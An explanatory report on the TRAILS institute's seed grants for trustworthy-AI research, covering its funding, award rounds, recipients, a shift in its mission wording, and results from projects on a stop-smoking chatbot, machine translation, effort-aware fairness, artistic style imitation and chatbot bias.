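# TRAILS seed grants for trustworthy AI research, 2023–2025

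## What is TRAILS, and how does it award its seed grants?

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) is a research institute run jointly by four American universities: the University of Maryland (UMD), George Washington University (GW), Morgan State University and Cornell University. Its funding comes from two US government agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. TRAILS researchers study how to build artificial intelligence systems that deserve people's trust, and how people come to trust or distrust the systems they already use.

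TRAILS gives part of its federal money to faculty at the four universities as seed grants. These are small, short awards that let a team start a project and collect the first results it needs to win larger grants elsewhere. Between January 2024 and August 2026, TRAILS announced 25 seed grants in four rounds, worth a total of about $3.45 million by its own figures.

### The institute and its federal award

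UMD announced the institute on 4 May 2023, in UMD Right Now's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023). TRAILS was one of seven new national AI institutes that together received $140 million. UMIACS, the UMD computing institute that handles administration for TRAILS, reports in *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024) that UMD contributes computing and the study of how people interact with computers. GW brings systems engineering and expertise in the law and governance of AI. Morgan State works on bias and inequity in AI, and Cornell on human behaviour and decision-making. NIST provides money and works with the researchers on measures, benchmarks and certification methods.

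TRAILS distinguishes trust, a person's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves it. At the launch, Hal Daumé III, the UMD computer scientist who directs TRAILS, said some people "overtrust" AI by relying on it for things it cannot do, while others "undertrust" it and avoid tools that could help them. The institute's stated goal is therefore to match trust to trustworthiness, which in some cases would mean less trust.

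TRAILS organises its research into four lines of work, which it calls thrusts, and uses the same four to choose seed projects:

- Participatory design means designing a system together with the people who will use it or feel its effects. Katie Shilton of UMD led this thrust at the launch.
- Methods covers algorithms and metrics that reflect those people's values and interests. Tom Goldstein, also of UMD, led it.
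- Sense-making is the study of how people judge AI systems, and whether a system's reliability, fairness or transparency leads them to an appropriate level of trust. David Broniatowski of GW led it.
- Governance concerns how policymakers can foster trust in AI and bring more people into decisions about it. Susan Ariel Aaronson of GW led it.

The federal money comes through NSF cooperative agreement 2229885, a type of award in which the agency stays involved in the work. It runs from 1 June 2023 to 31 May 2028. The announced total is $20 million, which NSF commits in instalments. HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a commercial site's record of the award, lists $17,190,049 in obligated (formally committed) funds as of 10 September 2025. The first commitment was $2,250,000. UMD College of Information's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*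 lists only $7,626,273 "awarded to date" beside the $20 million total, which looks like a figure from an earlier year.

### How the scheme works

The institute's lead faculty came up with the idea of seed grants in meetings after the May 2023 launch. According to GW Today's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding* (2024), they were discussing how to advance research and outreach, and concluded that seed grants could quickly draw on the talent at all four universities. They invited proposals that autumn, with a deadline of 7 October 2023 and decisions due on 31 October, but TRAILS announced no grants until 24 January 2024.

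TRAILS's *Call for Research Funding Proposals* gives the rules for that first competition. Any full-time or part-time faculty member at the four universities could apply, whatever their discipline and whether or not they already worked with TRAILS. Applicants submitted a project description of at most four pages, a budget and a data management plan. TRAILS suggested limits of $150,000 in direct costs and 12 months. The money could cover graduate students, travel, equipment, payments to study participants and about one month of a professor's salary. TRAILS expected to make 5 to 10 awards a year.

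The TRAILS research council reviewed the proposals. Specialists in the relevant thrust read each one, and the council could bring in outside reviewers if needed. Reviewers looked for a feasible method, a realistic budget and timeline, and a fit with the institute's mission, which included promoting the participation of underrepresented groups. Teams that spanned universities, schools or disciplines had an advantage. UMIACS identified one member of the review committee, Virginia Byrne of Morgan State. None of the four award announcements gives the number of applications, so it is hard to say how competitive the scheme is.

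Successful teams had to file a report within a month of finishing, share their findings with other TRAILS researchers and submit at least one publication to a scholarly outlet, though it did not have to be accepted. First-round projects could apply for a renewal, but TRAILS described the grants as pilot funds and required every applicant to include a plan for getting outside funding afterwards. When the first awards were announced, Broniatowski said that seed funding would help teams build the case for larger efforts involving several institutions.

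By its third round, in 2025, TRAILS was doing more to help people apply. It invited optional letters of intent by 7 March and full proposals by 4 April, and ran office hours, roundtables and mixers where researchers from the different universities could find collaborators (TRAILS, 2025).

### The four rounds

The first-round total below comes from UMIACS and the first-round range from Cornell. UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024) dates the second round to 10 September 2024, and TRAILS published that round's range. The third-round figures are from TRAILS (2025). The fourth-round figures are also from TRAILS, and Ventsias (2026) reported the same amounts on 5 August 2026. The last two columns are counts from the lists of investigators.

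| Announced | Grants | Total | Range per grant | Projects with a Morgan State investigator | Projects with Daumé or Broniatowski as investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | just over $1.5 million | $100,000–$150,000 (conflicts with the total) | 0 | 3 |
| September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | $115,000–$150,000 | 1 | 2 |
| July 2025 | 7 | just over $750,000 | $50,000–$150,000 | 1 | 0 |
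| August 2026 | 5 | just over $515,000 | $40,000–$160,000 | 1 | 1 |

Based on these totals, the 20 grants in the first three rounds add up to about $2.9 million, or roughly 15% of the $20 million award. The fourth round brings the total to about $3.45 million, or 17%. The announcements give totals and ranges but not the amounts of individual grants, so readers can't compare what a project cost with what it produced.

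The first-round figures are inconsistent. The total given for the eight grants is just over $1.5 million, an average of about $187,500 each. But Cornell Bowers CIS's *Jung, Peng and Gao Receive AI Seed Funding*, a story from one winner's own college, puts each grant between $100,000 and $150,000, which would total at most $1.2 million.

Overheads might explain the gap. The $150,000 limit in the 2023 call applied to direct costs, and universities normally add a percentage for buildings and administration. If every team had asked for the full $150,000 and overheads had added 25%, the total would be $1.5 million, but no source gives this explanation. The call also allowed teams to exceed the limit if they could justify it, so a few large grants might explain the gap instead.

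No correction has turned up. The $1.5 million figure appeared again in August 2026 in *GW Researchers Receive New Grants to Study Applications of Trustworthy AI*, a story by Sarah Gross that TRAILS reposted from the GW Hatchet, GW's student newspaper. If the Cornell range is right and the total is wrong, the first three rounds cost at most about $2.6 million, or 13% of the award. The totals for the three later rounds all fit their published ranges.

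Whichever figure is right, annual spending on seed grants has fallen. TRAILS announced around $2.2 million in seed grants in 2024 (or up to $1.9 million, using the Cornell range), $750,000 in 2025, and $515,000 in 2026. Broniatowski, by then deputy director, told the Hatchet that the change reflected "a gradual transition" from exploring new ideas to sustained investment in areas and projects that had shown promise. He added that TRAILS also funds work outside the research seed scheme. Neither his comments nor the announcements include the amount of that sustained investment, so readers cannot check how much of the money moved there.

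### Who received the grants

GW has at least one investigator on 17 of the 25 projects and UMD on 16, compared with 4 for Cornell and 3 for Morgan State. None of the eight first-round projects had a Morgan State investigator, although a Morgan State professor helped review the proposals. Every round since has had exactly one. The uneven spread is not surprising, because UMD and GW lead the institute and employed all four of the original thrust leaders. Without knowing how many applications came from each university, outsiders cannot tell whether Morgan State faculty applied unsuccessfully or seldom applied.

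TRAILS prefers teams with investigators from more than one of its four universities, and 15 of the 25 projects have such teams. The other ten have investigators only from GW or only from UMD, and four of those were funded in the July 2025 round.

The announcements list 52 investigators, ten of them on more than one project. Broniatowski is on five, more than anyone else. Valerie Reyna, who leads Cornell's part of TRAILS, and Zoe Szajnfarber, a GW systems engineer, are on three each. TRAILS did not describe any of the later grants as a renewal. The closest case is probably a 2025 award to Adam Aviv of GW, Michelle Mazurek of UMD and a third researcher to widen access to evaluation tools from earlier TRAILS-supported work. Aviv and Mazurek had also won a first-round grant together.

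TRAILS's seed grants go to its own faculty, sometimes including its leaders. Its leaders were investigators on three of the eight projects in the first round, two of five in the second, none of seven in the third and one of five in the fourth. Daumé was on one of the first-round projects, and Broniatowski, who led TRAILS's work at GW at the time of the first round, was on the other five projects. Both men are also investigators on the federal award itself, so it is reasonable to expect them to do research under it.

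Who judged their proposals matters more. The 2023 call required applicants to state clearly any conflict of interest among a project's personnel, but it did not specify what happens when a member of the research council, or a close colleague of one, applies. TRAILS may well have had an internal rule for such cases. No published evidence shows that Daumé or Broniatowski reviewed his own proposal or influenced the decision on it.

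Morgan State has a larger role in a separate, smaller TRAILS scheme, the Broader Impact Awards. GW Engineering's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026) reports that TRAILS announced 11 of these awards in March 2026, worth up to $25,000 each. They mostly support teaching and outreach, such as summer camps for high school students, workshops for teachers and training for public librarians. Morgan State staff lead or co-lead six of the 11 projects, according to the full list in UMD Department of Computer Science's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards*. The seed grants alone therefore understate the university's role in TRAILS, though the sums are small. Six awards at the maximum would total $150,000, about the same as one large seed grant.

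### A change in the stated mission

When TRAILS announced its first grants in January 2024, it described its mission as moving AI from a practice driven primarily by technological innovation to one based on ethics, human rights and participation from "communities whose voices have previously been marginalized". That wording dated from the launch of TRAILS, and NIST used a close variant on its website. In its 2023 call, TRAILS similarly asked for proposals that would "center voices that have been marginalized and minoritized in mainstream AI".

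By July 2025, the announced aim was a practice of AI that encourages "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science with a focus on "human rights and human flourishing". The new mission sentence kept human rights but dropped ethics and marginalised communities, and it made innovation part of the goal rather than something to move away from. The projects changed less. One of the seven July 2025 grants went to a study in which young people, parents and educators help to define AI literacy, which would have fitted easily within the 2023 call.

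NSF had restated its priorities a few months earlier, in April 2025. In *Updates on priorities*, then-director Sethuraman Panchanathan wrote that work to broaden participation in science should create opportunities for all Americans and not favour some groups at the expense of others. Research whose impact was limited to subgroups defined by protected characteristics did not fit the agency's priorities, though NSF would still support work on such characteristics where the research question required it. In a notice to its researchers, NJIT, a public university in New Jersey, quoted NSF as saying it had terminated awards that did not align with its priorities, including some on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the guidance on broadening participation covered all current and future awards. That would include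 the TRAILS agreement. MeriTalk also noted that researchers could keep working with minority-serving institutions, which include Morgan State, a historically Black university.

TRAILS gave no reason for the new wording. The timing suggests a possible link to NSF's statement, but neither the statement nor the coverage of it mentions the institute. HigherGov still listed the federal award as ongoing in September 2025, and the award's official abstract still included a commitment to "historically marginalized and minoritized groups" of learners and users. By March 2026 TRAILS was describing its purpose as turning AI from "tech first" to "people first", and it presented the Broader Impact Awards as a way to give the communities most affected by new technologies a voice in shaping them.

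## What did the projects on trust in AI find?

Nine of the seed projects study how people rely on AI systems and whether the systems deserve that reliance. Two, both from the first round, have led to published experiments, one on a chatbot meant to help people stop smoking and the other on machine translation. Smokers in a small pilot mostly trusted the chatbot, but the team has not yet published a test of whether it helps anyone quit. The translation experiments found that people who don't know the original language often cannot tell when a translation is wrong, and rely on it anyway. The other seven projects have produced much less so far.

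### The stop-smoking chatbot

Lorien Abroms, a professor of public health at GW, and David Broniatowski won a grant to study whether chatbots such as ChatGPT are reliable enough to support a stop-smoking programme, and whether smokers would accept and trust one. They began by checking the chatbots' answers, without involving any smokers. In a study published in January 2025, Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues, in *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines*, put 12 common questions to three chatbots:

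- Sarah is a health chatbot that the World Health Organization (WHO) released in April 2024. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.
- BeFreeGPT was the team's own stop-smoking bot. The team gave it national guidelines and a National Cancer Institute guidebook, and told it to follow them. It ran on a January 2024 version of GPT-4.
- BasicGPT used the same version of GPT-4 with almost no instructions, to represent what an ordinary ChatGPT user would see.

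The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions and ranged from "how do I quit smoking" to questions about quitting with nicotine gum, hypnosis or a necklace. Each bot answered each question once, for a total of 36 answers. Two people independently scored the first 150 words of each answer on nine items, and a third settled any disagreements.

Six of the items covered the content of public health guidelines. An answer earned one point each for a way to handle cravings, professional counselling, support from friends and family, nicotine replacement, other prescription drugs, and the absence of misinformation. The other three covered manner: clear language, empathy, and an attempt to keep the conversation going.

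The overall scores below are as published. The next two columns are averages calculated from the published item scores, and the last column converts the published percentages into counts.

| Chatbot | Overall score | Six guideline items | Three manner items | Answers with misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah (WHO) | 72.2% | 60% | 97% | 1 of 12 |
| BeFreeGPT (the team's own) | 50% | 47% | 58% | 4 of 12 |
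| BasicGPT (generic) | 47.8% | 56% | 33% | 3 of 12 |

On average, the answers met 57.1% of the items. Sarah scored highest, mostly because it asked follow-up questions and used a supportive counselling style in nearly every answer, as WHO had instructed it to. On guideline content, it scored only slightly higher than the generic bot, and the team's own bot came last even though the team had supplied it with the guidelines.

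The researchers counted an answer as misinformation if it recommended a way of quitting that the US Preventive Services Task Force, the expert panel behind the national guidelines, does not recommend. Eight of the 36 answers (22%) did. Across these eight answers, every bot recommended gummies, the team's two bots each recommended a necklace and hypnosis, and BeFreeGPT suggested switching to a vape and gradually lowering the nicotine strength.

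The 22% figure measures departures from one country's guidelines, so suggesting a soothing necklace counts the same as a dangerous suggestion would. It also depends heavily on the choice of questions. A third of them were about methods the guidelines do not recommend, and someone who asked only about medication would probably have seen far fewer errors.

The study covers only certain 2024 models and one set of questions. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and the researchers collected only one answer per bot. All the bots had instructions to keep their replies short, which may explain some of the omissions.

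The team then revised its bot and renamed it BeFreeBot. They told it to show more empathy and ask follow-up questions, added a list of approved stop-smoking products, and moved it to a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, by Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, describes a test with 23 smokers recruited online in January and February 2025. All of them received BeFree, an automated programme that sends one or two text messages a day for 30 days. They could also text questions to the chatbot, but only at a separate phone number.

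Sixteen of the 23 texted the bot at least once, and four of them sent 30 or more messages. Conversations took place on an average of only 3.9 days. Of the 17 people who answered the question about trust, 12 said they trusted the bot's responses. Only 7 of 19 said they would prefer an AI counsellor to a human one.

After four weeks, 7 of the 23 participants (30%) reported that they had not smoked in the past week, with people who did not reply counted as smokers. In a group this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem, because everyone received the text messages and earlier text-message programmes have roughly doubled quit rates on their own. Participants also had to set a quit date when they enrolled, so it is not surprising that 17 of the 19 who completed the final survey had tried to quit.

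The bot's answers looked better than in the earlier study. Coders found nothing in its 328 messages that contradicted the guidelines, although some coders had helped develop the bot. The new instructions or the newer model may have helped. But smokers chose their own questions this time, and the topics the study lists, such as medication, stress and meditation, do not include the gummies and necklaces that had caused problems before. The pilot measured how much people trusted the bot, but not whether that trust was well judged or whether they would notice a bad answer.

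Neither paper names TRAILS as a funder. A George Washington University press release, *AI Powered Chatbot Shows Promise in Smoking Cessation* (2025), credits TRAILS with funding the pilot. The earlier study matches the grant only in its team and research question, although the pilot used a direct successor to that study's chatbot.

A randomised trial, registered as NCT07079306, would include the missing control group. *ChatGPT-Supported Text Messaging Program for Smoking Cessation*, a copy of the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a plan to randomly assign 150 smokers to the text messages alone or to the messages plus the chatbot. Any difference between the groups could be attributed to the chatbot.

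Even so, the trial may not show whether the chatbot helps people quit. Its official title on Tundra Space refers to engagement and satisfaction, though the summary also mentions quitting outcomes. With 75 people in each group, and if 30% of the text-only group quit, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the chatbot raised the quit rate to about 52%. A smaller benefit, which seems more likely, could easily be missed.

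It is also unclear whether the trial has started. AI Analytics' copy of the entry gives a start date of 1 October 2025 and an expected finish of 30 January 2026. Syfrah, another site that republishes registry data, still listed the trial as not yet recruiting in June 2026. GW had last updated the entry on 3 October 2025, so either the trial is late or the entry is out of date. No results have turned up.

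### Machine translation

Marine Carpuat and Ge Gao of UMD received a first-round grant to study people's "mental models" of translation systems, meaning their ideas about what a system can do and where it fails. They wanted to know how people decide whether a translation is right, and how to teach people to judge translations better.

Both researchers were part of a team that studied the first question at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on responses from 452 visitors. Each visitor helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find a lost item. In four rounds, they read a Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the place in the message. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

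The translations in the first and last rounds were correct. Those in the middle two contained errors, and the researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three types:

- Awkward English that did not affect the choice of picture, such as "bristle instrument" for a string instrument.
- A change in meaning that did not affect the choice.
- A change in meaning that pointed to the wrong picture. In one message the character had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The translation had "write" instead, which suggested a wall of handwritten notes rather than the museum's decorated floor.

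Visitors with strong Spanish noticed all three types of error, while those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not changes in meaning. Those with no Spanish did not reliably notice any errors, even awkward phrasing that other English speakers had spotted when the researchers checked their materials. Misleading translations made visitors with little or no Spanish much more likely to choose the wrong picture, but visitors' confidence did not change significantly with the type of error.

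Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the language often rely on a translation because they cannot check it, not because they are sure it is right. Visitors who met misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but this did not help those who knew too little Spanish to do so. Their conclusion seems plausible, but only 63 visitors had no Spanish and only 36 were highly proficient. These groups are small when divided among three conditions, so failing to detect an effect in one of them is weak evidence that there was none.

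The study also asked whether people would use the translator again. On a five-point scale, willingness averaged 3.00 after harmless changes in meaning, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after awkward but harmless English. Awkward wording put people off at least as much as errors that sent them to the wrong place, so their willingness to reuse a translator is a poor guide to whether it deserves trust. But the differences are small and come from one short game with nothing at stake.

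In a later experiment on the teaching side of the grant, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested whether 45 people could learn where a speech translation system goes wrong (*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*). The researchers included Carpuat but not Gao.

Participants heard passages of spoken French and saw an English translation by Whisper, OpenAI's speech model. For each sentence, they could accept Whisper's translation or ask for a professional one. A separate AI model then used the resulting text to answer a multiple-choice question. A right answer earned up to 12 points, with a deduction for each professional translation, and a wrong answer lost six. To score well, participants had to request professional translations only for sentences with errors that could affect the answer.

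People who knew French fairly well or fluently improved over the 16 questions. Those with only basic French did not, and tended to request professional translations more often out of caution. Errors that left a sentence incomplete or unnatural were among the easiest to learn to spot. Nobody had much success learning that the system did worse on sport than on science.

The researchers also tried two kinds of help, with 15 people in each condition:

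| Help provided | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript of the French speech | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Likely errors highlighted | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlighting produced the largest number of correct answers but the lowest score, because people tended to replace whatever was highlighted, even when no change was needed. Scores were higher overall with the transcript, but the benefit came from people with intermediate French, whose average rose from 30.0 to 56.7. Fluent speakers scored lower with the transcript than without it, perhaps because they listened less carefully.

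Each of those subgroups had only four to seven people, so its figures could easily change in a larger study. Han and colleagues also chose passages in which 11 of the 16 translations contained an error serious enough to produce a wrong answer. People may find it harder to learn a system's weaknesses in everyday use, where serious errors are presumably rarer and nobody scores their answers.

Both papers acknowledge support from TRAILS and other NSF grants. They cite the institute's overall federal award, not a particular seed grant, so they don't show which part of the TRAILS budget funded the work. The museum study closely matches the seed project's team and research question, while the speech study matches the question but involved only half of the team.

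### The other seven projects

Huaishu Peng and Gao of UMD, with Malte Jung of Cornell, are developing small robots that convey nods, gestures and glances between blind and sighted colleagues. One prototype travels along the user's arm on a cloth track and signals by vibration or sound. TRAILS's *Embodied AI Can Close the Nonverbal Communication Gap for Blind Individuals* describes a survey of more than 100 blind and sighted people and a series of design sessions with both groups, but reports no findings from either. No paper by the team on this project has turned up.

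The project received two seed grants in 2024, together worth almost $230,000 according to the University of Maryland, but it appears only once in the lists of winners. If other first-round projects also received two grants, that could explain why the round's total seems too high for the published range per grant.

Jordan Boyd-Graber and Mohit Iyyer of UMD received a third-round grant to collect hard questions about images, put them to skilled human players, and use the results to diagnose weaknesses in AI models. TRAILS says many existing tests of this kind are artificial or easy to game. The closest match to the project is QANTA, a quiz competition for people and AI systems that added image questions in June 2026. Its organisers asked for questions that human experts could answer but AI could not. The competition's website does not mention TRAILS or give results, so the evidence for a link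 is Boyd-Graber's involvement and the similar topic.

Boyd-Graber's group has published a similar test for sound. *AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,690 questions about audio clips, most of them from human trivia writers. People answered about 32% correctly, while 18 AI models averaged under 9%. Most of the models were small, and the two large ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current.

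On a four-option multiple-choice version, the models averaged 15.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Some of the gap may therefore come from unusable replies or especially tempting wrong answers rather than an inability to understand sound. The study illustrates the approach but is not a result of the seed project, which concerns images and includes a researcher who did not work on *AUDITA*.

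Erica Gralla and Rebecca Hwa of GW are studying the use of large language models (LLMs) in disaster recovery, with data from the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. They plan to examine how people used news, social networks and government updates to decide whether to evacuate. It is unclear from TRAILS's description whether residents used LLMs at the time or the researchers are using them to analyse the data. A search found no paper by this team on the fires.

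The award announcements describe the remaining four projects only as plans, though the teams may have published since:

- **Home robots for families of autistic children.** Chung Hyuk Park and Zoe Szajnfarber of GW and Hernisa Kacorri of UMD proposed robots that would work alongside parents at home. UMIACS described a plan to involve families from a range of racial, ethnic and economic backgrounds, and to study whether working as a team builds trust between people and robots.
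- **AI health misinformation.** Valerie Reyna of Cornell and Broniatowski set out to compare people's trust in health information from AI with their trust in information from other people. They planned to use behavioural experiments and computer models to study how people interpret such information, especially when it is false or misleading.
- **Safer self-driving cars.** Peng Wei of GW and Furong Huang of UMD planned to work with a Federal Highway Administration laboratory on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. They wanted driving systems that cope with varied traffic and different kinds of driver behaviour. They also expected that combining language with visual information would increase the trust of drivers and passengers.
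- **Social media in crises.** Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia of UMD, with Gralla and Broniatowski, proposed a simulation of how platforms perform during a disaster or pandemic. According to TRAILS, the model would vary both the algorithms that decide what users see and the rules for how users interact. The team could then compare how well each type of platform spreads vital information and limits harmful content.

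## What did the projects on accountability, participation and governance produce?

Eleven of the seed projects deal with how to hold AI systems to account and how to involve the public in decisions about them. Three, all from the first round, have led to published research: a measure of fairness that accounts for effort, a tool that detects when an image generator imitates an artist's style, and several studies of how people judge chatbots. For the other eight, the evidence so far is mostly TRAILS's announced plans. Only one or two of the eleven would give the public a say in a decision. In most of the rest, people take part only as research subjects.

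### Fairness and effort

Courts and banks can use software to predict whether someone will commit another crime or fail to repay a debt. Researchers usually check such software for fairness in one of two ways. Group fairness compares results across groups, such as how often the software rates Black and White applicants as high risk. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results. Neither accounts for how people reached their current position, so two applicants with the same record count as equals even if one had to work much harder for it.

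Hal Daumé III, Furong Huang and Zubin Jelveh of UMD and Donald Braman, a law professor at GW, won a grant to develop "effort-aware" fairness. In *Effort-aware Fairness*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from a philosophical account of effort as a force that someone exerts against resistance. They adapt Newton's second law, in which force equals mass times acceleration, to define effort as inertia times acceleration. Inertia is disadvantage outside a person's control, such as growing up in poverty, and acceleration is how quickly the person's record is improving.

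Nguyen and colleagues calculate acceleration from running totals, so that someone whose income rises every year doesn't get a negative effort score. Suppose someone earns $60,000, $90,000 and $100,000 in three successive years. Their income rises by $30,000 and then by $10,000, so calculating directly from income gives an acceleration of minus $20,000. The running totals are $60,000, $150,000 and $250,000. They rise by $90,000 and then by $100,000, so the acceleration is plus $10,000. Someone with the same income history but twice the inertia would have twice the effort score, because they made the same progress against more resistance.

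A drawback of this solution is that the earlier $30,000 rise does not count, because the acceleration of the running total is the latest rise in income. In the team's tests, which used four years of data, the average acceleration was half the difference between the second and fourth years' incomes. Someone whose income doubled in the second year and then stayed level would therefore get the same acceleration as someone whose income never changed.

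Inertia is even harder to measure. The researchers had no data on people's childhood circumstances, so they used race as a stand-in. They divided each racial group's 2012 child poverty rate by the highest group's rate. They also converted acceleration to a number between 0 and 1 so that falling incomes would not produce negative scores. The last two columns below show the formula's results for the example above and for a household whose income stays the same.

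| Racial group | Child poverty rate | Inertia | Effort score in the example | Effort score with no change in income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Asian | 14% | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Pacific Islander | 25% | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| American Indian | 36% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Black | 39% | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that race is an imperfect proxy, but it has a very large effect on the scores. No White household can score above 0.33, however fast its income rises, while a Black household with an unchanged income scores 0.50. The formula also gives a White person who grew up poor the same low inertia as one who grew up rich. Data on individual childhoods would remove that error.

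The team registered its hypotheses and analysis in advance, then ran an experiment with 149 US participants in January 2025 to find out whether ordinary people care about trajectories. Each participant saw graphs of either arrests, from Maryland court records, or household incomes, from a Federal Reserve survey. They compared one person or household with four others, whose four-year trends and totals were either similar or different. For each pair, they rated the difference in trend, the difference in total and the overall difference.

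The overall ratings correlated more strongly with trends than with totals (0.71 against 0.50 for arrests, and 0.79 against 0.65 for income). Participants also gave each person or household a risk score they considered fair, and differences in those scores also followed trends more closely (0.42 against 0.21 for arrests, and 0.50 against 0.25 for income).

The results support only the trajectory half of the formula. The experiment didn't test inertia, because the graphs contained nothing about people's backgrounds. The results also don't show that participants saw a rising income as a sign of effort. Participants were judging the risk of a future crime or unpaid debt, and may have considered the trend because it seemed a better predictor. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, so people without one might judge differently.

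The team then used effort scores to audit some simple prediction models. One audit covered 704 households and three models that predicted whether a household had carried an unpaid credit card balance. One model, a random forest, was among the fairest between men and women overall, but among the least fair for households with effort scores of 0.4 to 0.6, a gap that an ordinary audit would have missed. But no White or Asian household can score that high under the formula, so the finding probably rests on a small part of the sample.

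A more basic problem with the individual version of the measure is that it limits how far two people's risk scores can differ, based on the differences in their effort and their totals, but sets no minimum difference. A model can therefore pass even if it doesn't use effort and gives the same score to two people with the same record, which is the situation the project set out to address. The group version comes closer to addressing it, because it checks whether people with similar effort scores get similar results regardless of race, sex or age.

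The preprint has no funding statement, so its link to the seed grant is inferred from its topic and its nine authors, who include all four of the grant's investigators. University of Maryland's *How to Make Critical Decision-Making Systems Fairer and Build Trust in AI* also lists Tin Nguyen, the preprint's first author, as a member of the investigators' project. UMIACS reported that the team would design algorithms to help auditors uncover and potentially correct unfair decisions. The preprint offers ways to measure unfairness, but not a method for correcting it.

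### Artistic style and copyright

Soheil Feizi, a UMD computer scientist, and Robert Brauneis, a law professor at GW, won a first-round grant to study how image generators represent artists' styles and whether a style is distinctive enough for the law to protect. US copyright law protects individual works but not styles, so an artist has a much weaker case against a new picture in their style than against a close copy of one of their paintings.

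In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) treat style as a set of features that recur across an artist's work. They built a tool, ArtSavant, and gave it about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists who each had at least 100 works on the website WikiArt. They argue that if software can tell who made a group of paintings, the artist must have a recognisable style.

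ArtSavant has two parts. The first is a neural network that predicts the artist of each image in a group and names an artist for the whole group only if at least half the predictions agree. In a test on paintings left out of its training, it recognised 89.3% of the artists. It cannot explain its predictions, which would make it hard to use in court.

The second part labels each image with terms such as "landscape" or "simple colors" and looks for combinations that few artists share. For example, only Gustave Loiseau's paintings combined landscape, simple colors and an impressionistic style. This method identified the correct artist 61.6% of the time, but a lawyer could show a jury both the labels and the matching pictures. The labels are partly a matter of opinion. When three people checked each of 1,000 labels, all three gave the same answer only 51% of the time.

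The researchers then prompted three image generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney) with the titles of real paintings and the artists' names. On average, the neural network matched the generated pictures to the intended artist for 20.2% of the 372 artists. The artists imitated most closely included Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, as well as the living artists Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

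The other 80% were not necessarily safe. The researchers used only simple prompts, and the network had learned from real paintings, so it may have missed some imitations in generated images. However, the 372 artists were unusually prolific and many were famous. Generators may be worse at imitating artists whose work appears less often online.

The 20% figure is also out of date. The two versions of Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, and developers have since released far more capable image generators. Moayeri and colleagues expected that style copying might become more common as models improved.

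Courts have also ruled on AI, though mostly on the separate issue of whether companies can train their models on copyrighted works without permission. The companies usually rely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware rejected this defence for a legal search tool, but noted that the tool was not generative AI. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted it for the training of language models by Anthropic and Meta, although one of them said such copying would often be illegal. These rulings did not give artists ownership of a style.

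The ArtSavant paper acknowledges the federal award that funds TRAILS, along with nine other grants and awards. It came out in April 2024, about three months after TRAILS announced the seed grant, so some of the work had probably begun before then. TRAILS can claim some of the credit, but how much is unclear. The grant also covered how to tell whether a generator's training data included a particular artwork, a question the paper leaves open.

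In a copyright case, a jury may have to decide whether two works are "substantially similar". Under a third-round grant, Brauneis is working with Valerie Reyna and Sarah Edelson of Cornell to study how jurors perceive such similarity. TRAILS describes three sets of experiments in which potential jurors read about copyright cases. In some descriptions, the works share an overall concept and feel, while in others they share surface details.

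The researchers will also vary how they explain what the AI system did to the original material. They want to know whether the explanation affects how similar people think the works are, and whether people consider the new work "transformative", meaning different enough in purpose or character to support a fair use defence. If it does, the outcome of a case could depend partly on how an expert witness describes the technology. The project was announced before it had any results.

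### Bias in chatbots

Adam Aviv of GW and Michelle Mazurek of UMD received $150,000 in the first round to study how people understand bias in AI systems. In the first of two parts outlined by TRAILS, people would try to make a chatbot give biased answers. The second would examine the warnings that AI companies publish and how users interpret them. One example is Google's notice that its Gemini chatbot may give inaccurate information about people.

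The first part produced *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 254 people in the US looked for problematic or unfair chatbot answers. In 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem.

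Aviv had predicted something like this when the project began, suggesting that people who failed to expose a bias might become more confident that none existed. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, which credits the work to the seed grant, reports that many participants treated a few trick questions as an audit. They tended to check for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or help with illegal acts, and could miss subtler social biases. A professional tone, quick replies and citations also made the chatbot seem reliable.

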